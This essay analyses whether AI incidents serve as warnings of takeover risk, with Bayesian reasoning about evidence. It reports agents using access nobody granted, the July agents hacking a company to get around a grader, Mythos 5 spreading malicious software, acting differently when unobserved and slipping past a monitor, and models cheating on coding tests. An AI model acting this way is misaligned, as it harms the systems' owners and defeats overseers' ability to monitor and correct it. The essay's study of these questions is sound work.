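One test is whether fixing the small failure would also help prevent the large one. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions would have saved PocketOS a lot of trouble, but it wouldn't have hindered the July agents, which were mostly copying data. Tighter control of credentials would have helped in both cases, because the PocketOS agent and the July agents all ran into an obstacle and then used access that nobody had meant to give them. How the PocketOS agent got its access is therefore better evidence about takeovers than the deletion itself,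 which is poor evidence.

This affects which incidents are worth counting. For judging the risk of a takeover, the deletions that Al Hasan and Biswas confirmed matter less than the cases in which agents bypassed access restrictions, even if those cases did no damage. The number of deletions could even be misleading, because more capable agents should make fewer blunders, and a company's deletions could fall while its agents got better at bypassing restrictions. A low injury rate at Texas City misled BP's managers in a similar way.

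### Why a failed attempt might come first

METR found that agents were good at software but much weaker at stealth and strategic judgement. An agent that can break into a network but can't tell whether it will get away with it may well try too early, and people would see the attempt fail. The July agents showed poor judgement when they broke into a company to get around a grader that didn't exist.

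The number of agents also makes an early failure more likely, because among many thousands of runs, the first serious attempt may come from an unusually reckless agent rather than an unusually capable one. Developers replace their models every few weeks, so a model that cared about keeping its aims and expected its successor to have different ones would have a reason to act before it was ready.

The chance of a warning depends heavily on how long agents spend at the stage where they might try to seize power but would fail. Suppose each month of that stage brings a 10% chance of an attempt that people notice. If the stage lasts a year, there is a 72% chance of at least one warning. If rapid progress shortens the stage to three months, the chance is 27%. The agents' caution has an even larger effect in this example. If it reduces the monthly chance to 1%, the chance of a warning over a whole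 year is only 11%. These figures are invented, but they show why people who expect rapid progress also tend to expect less warning.

### Why there might be no clear warning

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, doubt that a clear warning will come. In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), on the book's website, they argue that an AI capable of killing everyone wouldn't make a clumsy attempt first, and that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence wouldn't destroy a tenth of the planet.

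They expect any disaster that people survive to come from a much weaker system, so people could easily draw the wrong lesson from it. For example, if a terrorist tricked a model into helping make a biological weapon, AI companies might say that a smarter model would have seen through the trick, and use the disaster as a reason to build one.

This argument is most convincing if one system suddenly moves far ahead of all the others, and less so while companies run many models of different abilities, because a weaker model with similar faults could reveal the danger. The argument about wrong lessons holds in both cases.

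Cotra says, more modestly, that she isn't sure people will get another warning as clear as the one in July before it is too late. Future agents could cover their tracks better than the July agents did, and AI companies could play down or hide their problems.

Anthropic found some evidence for this worry when it questioned Mythos 5 about its own incident. The model's answers were inconsistent, but it was more likely to acknowledge possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. One of Anthropic's new monitoring systems would have missed the incident, because the model's written reasoning led it to classify the targets as simulated. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, partly because they increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

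### How much an incident should change someone's mind

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a probability in the light of evidence. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that agents will cause a catastrophe unless developers change course. Call this "the danger". They also think that a serious incident within the next year has a probability of 0.9 if the danger is real and 0.3 if it isn't. If an incident happens, the rule gives

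0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.25

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 worlds, the danger is real in 100. An incident occurs in 90 of those 100 and in 270 of the other 900. The danger is therefore real in 90 of the 360 worlds with an incident, or 25%, and in 10 of the 640 worlds without one, or about 1.6%.

Now suppose that dangerous agents are good at waiting or hiding, so that the probability of an incident is only 0.35 if the danger is real. An incident then raises the probability that the danger is real from 10% to about 11%, and a year without one lowers it only to about 9%.

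| Chance of an incident if the danger is real | Chance if it isn't | Belief after an incident | Belief after a quiet year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 25% | 1.6% |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 11% | 5% |
| 0.35 | 0.3 | 11% | 9% |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 7% | 11% |

The last row assumes that dangerous agents hide so well that a year with few incidents is slight evidence of danger. It would be a mistake to start from this unusual assumption, because someone who expects concealment that good can treat almost any result as a reason to worry.

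The second row is close to the view many security specialists took of the July attack. If OpenAI's isolation was so poor that such an attack was likely even without a deeper danger, the attack is weak evidence of one. Cotra would presumably use a much lower number than 0.8, because the attack's scale and the cooperation involved surprised her. People who agree on the facts of the attack can therefore still disagree about how worrying it is.

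People can also overcount related incidents. With the numbers in the first row, each independent incident triples the odds that the danger is real, so four would raise a 10% belief to 90%. But the four incidents Anthropic disclosed are closer to one piece of evidence than to four, because they all happened in tests built by the same outside partner, with the same kind of faulty setup. An incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August is more independent. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and it still took unauthorised actions.

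### Whether anyone acted on the warnings

In August 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares described the response to earlier warning signs as "more or less, a collective shrug". Their examples included Claude models that cheated on coding problems and an OpenAI model that succeeded in a security challenge by hacking. They also pointed out that governments hadn't stopped the riskiest research on viruses even after the COVID pandemic, which a laboratory leak may have caused.

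After July, Anthropic searched its records for similar cases and published what it found. Meta also disclosed that its models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. After finding the January break-in, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and Claude found no further incidents as serious as the four.

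Anthropic also changed its view of the incidents. In July it described them as closer to operational failures, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. Mythos 5 had published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and had then got into a security company's database. When Anthropic later edited the record to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic now thinks the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue.

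METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents. The agreement covers an initial eight weeks and gives METR access to employees and to transcripts from outside the dates of the incidents. This is broader access than OpenAI allowed in August. As of early December 2026, METR doesn't appear to have published any results.

METR has published other work on Anthropic, with varying access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold. METR saw a great deal of private data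 for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so the public can't check its conclusions.

Besides disclosing information, OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September because the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This is the best evidence that the July attack, or the scrutiny that followed it, changed what a company was willing to release. The delay was short, though, as a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, which Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* (2026).

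The industry's response also included a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Anthropic says it supports a coordinated and verifiable approach to the pace of AI development, so that safety research has time to keep up. A letter can't provide that verification, and without verification each company still has to trust its rivals to slow down.

Yudkowsky and Soares make a more serious complaint, which the response to the July incident hasn't answered. After the Apollo 1 fire killed three astronauts in 1967, NASA's engineers traced the probable causes and changed the spacecraft. AI companies, they argue, retrain a model until the bad behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong. Anthropic looked for the source of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and couldn't identify a single root cause. In its recreation of the incident, two newer models misbehaved about 30% of the time instead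 of 80%. Some evidence suggests that extra alignment training contributed to this improvement, but the result is still very close to the pattern Yudkowsky and Soares described.

Governments have mostly asked for documents. Fifteen American states told OpenAI to preserve its records, and Alabama's attorney general later sent a subpoena. In October the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

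Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants the law to require companies to publish records of what their engineers asked for and what the agents did. The European Union already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. But The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that this duty begins only when a company puts a model on the market, and OpenAI never released the research model behind most of the attack.
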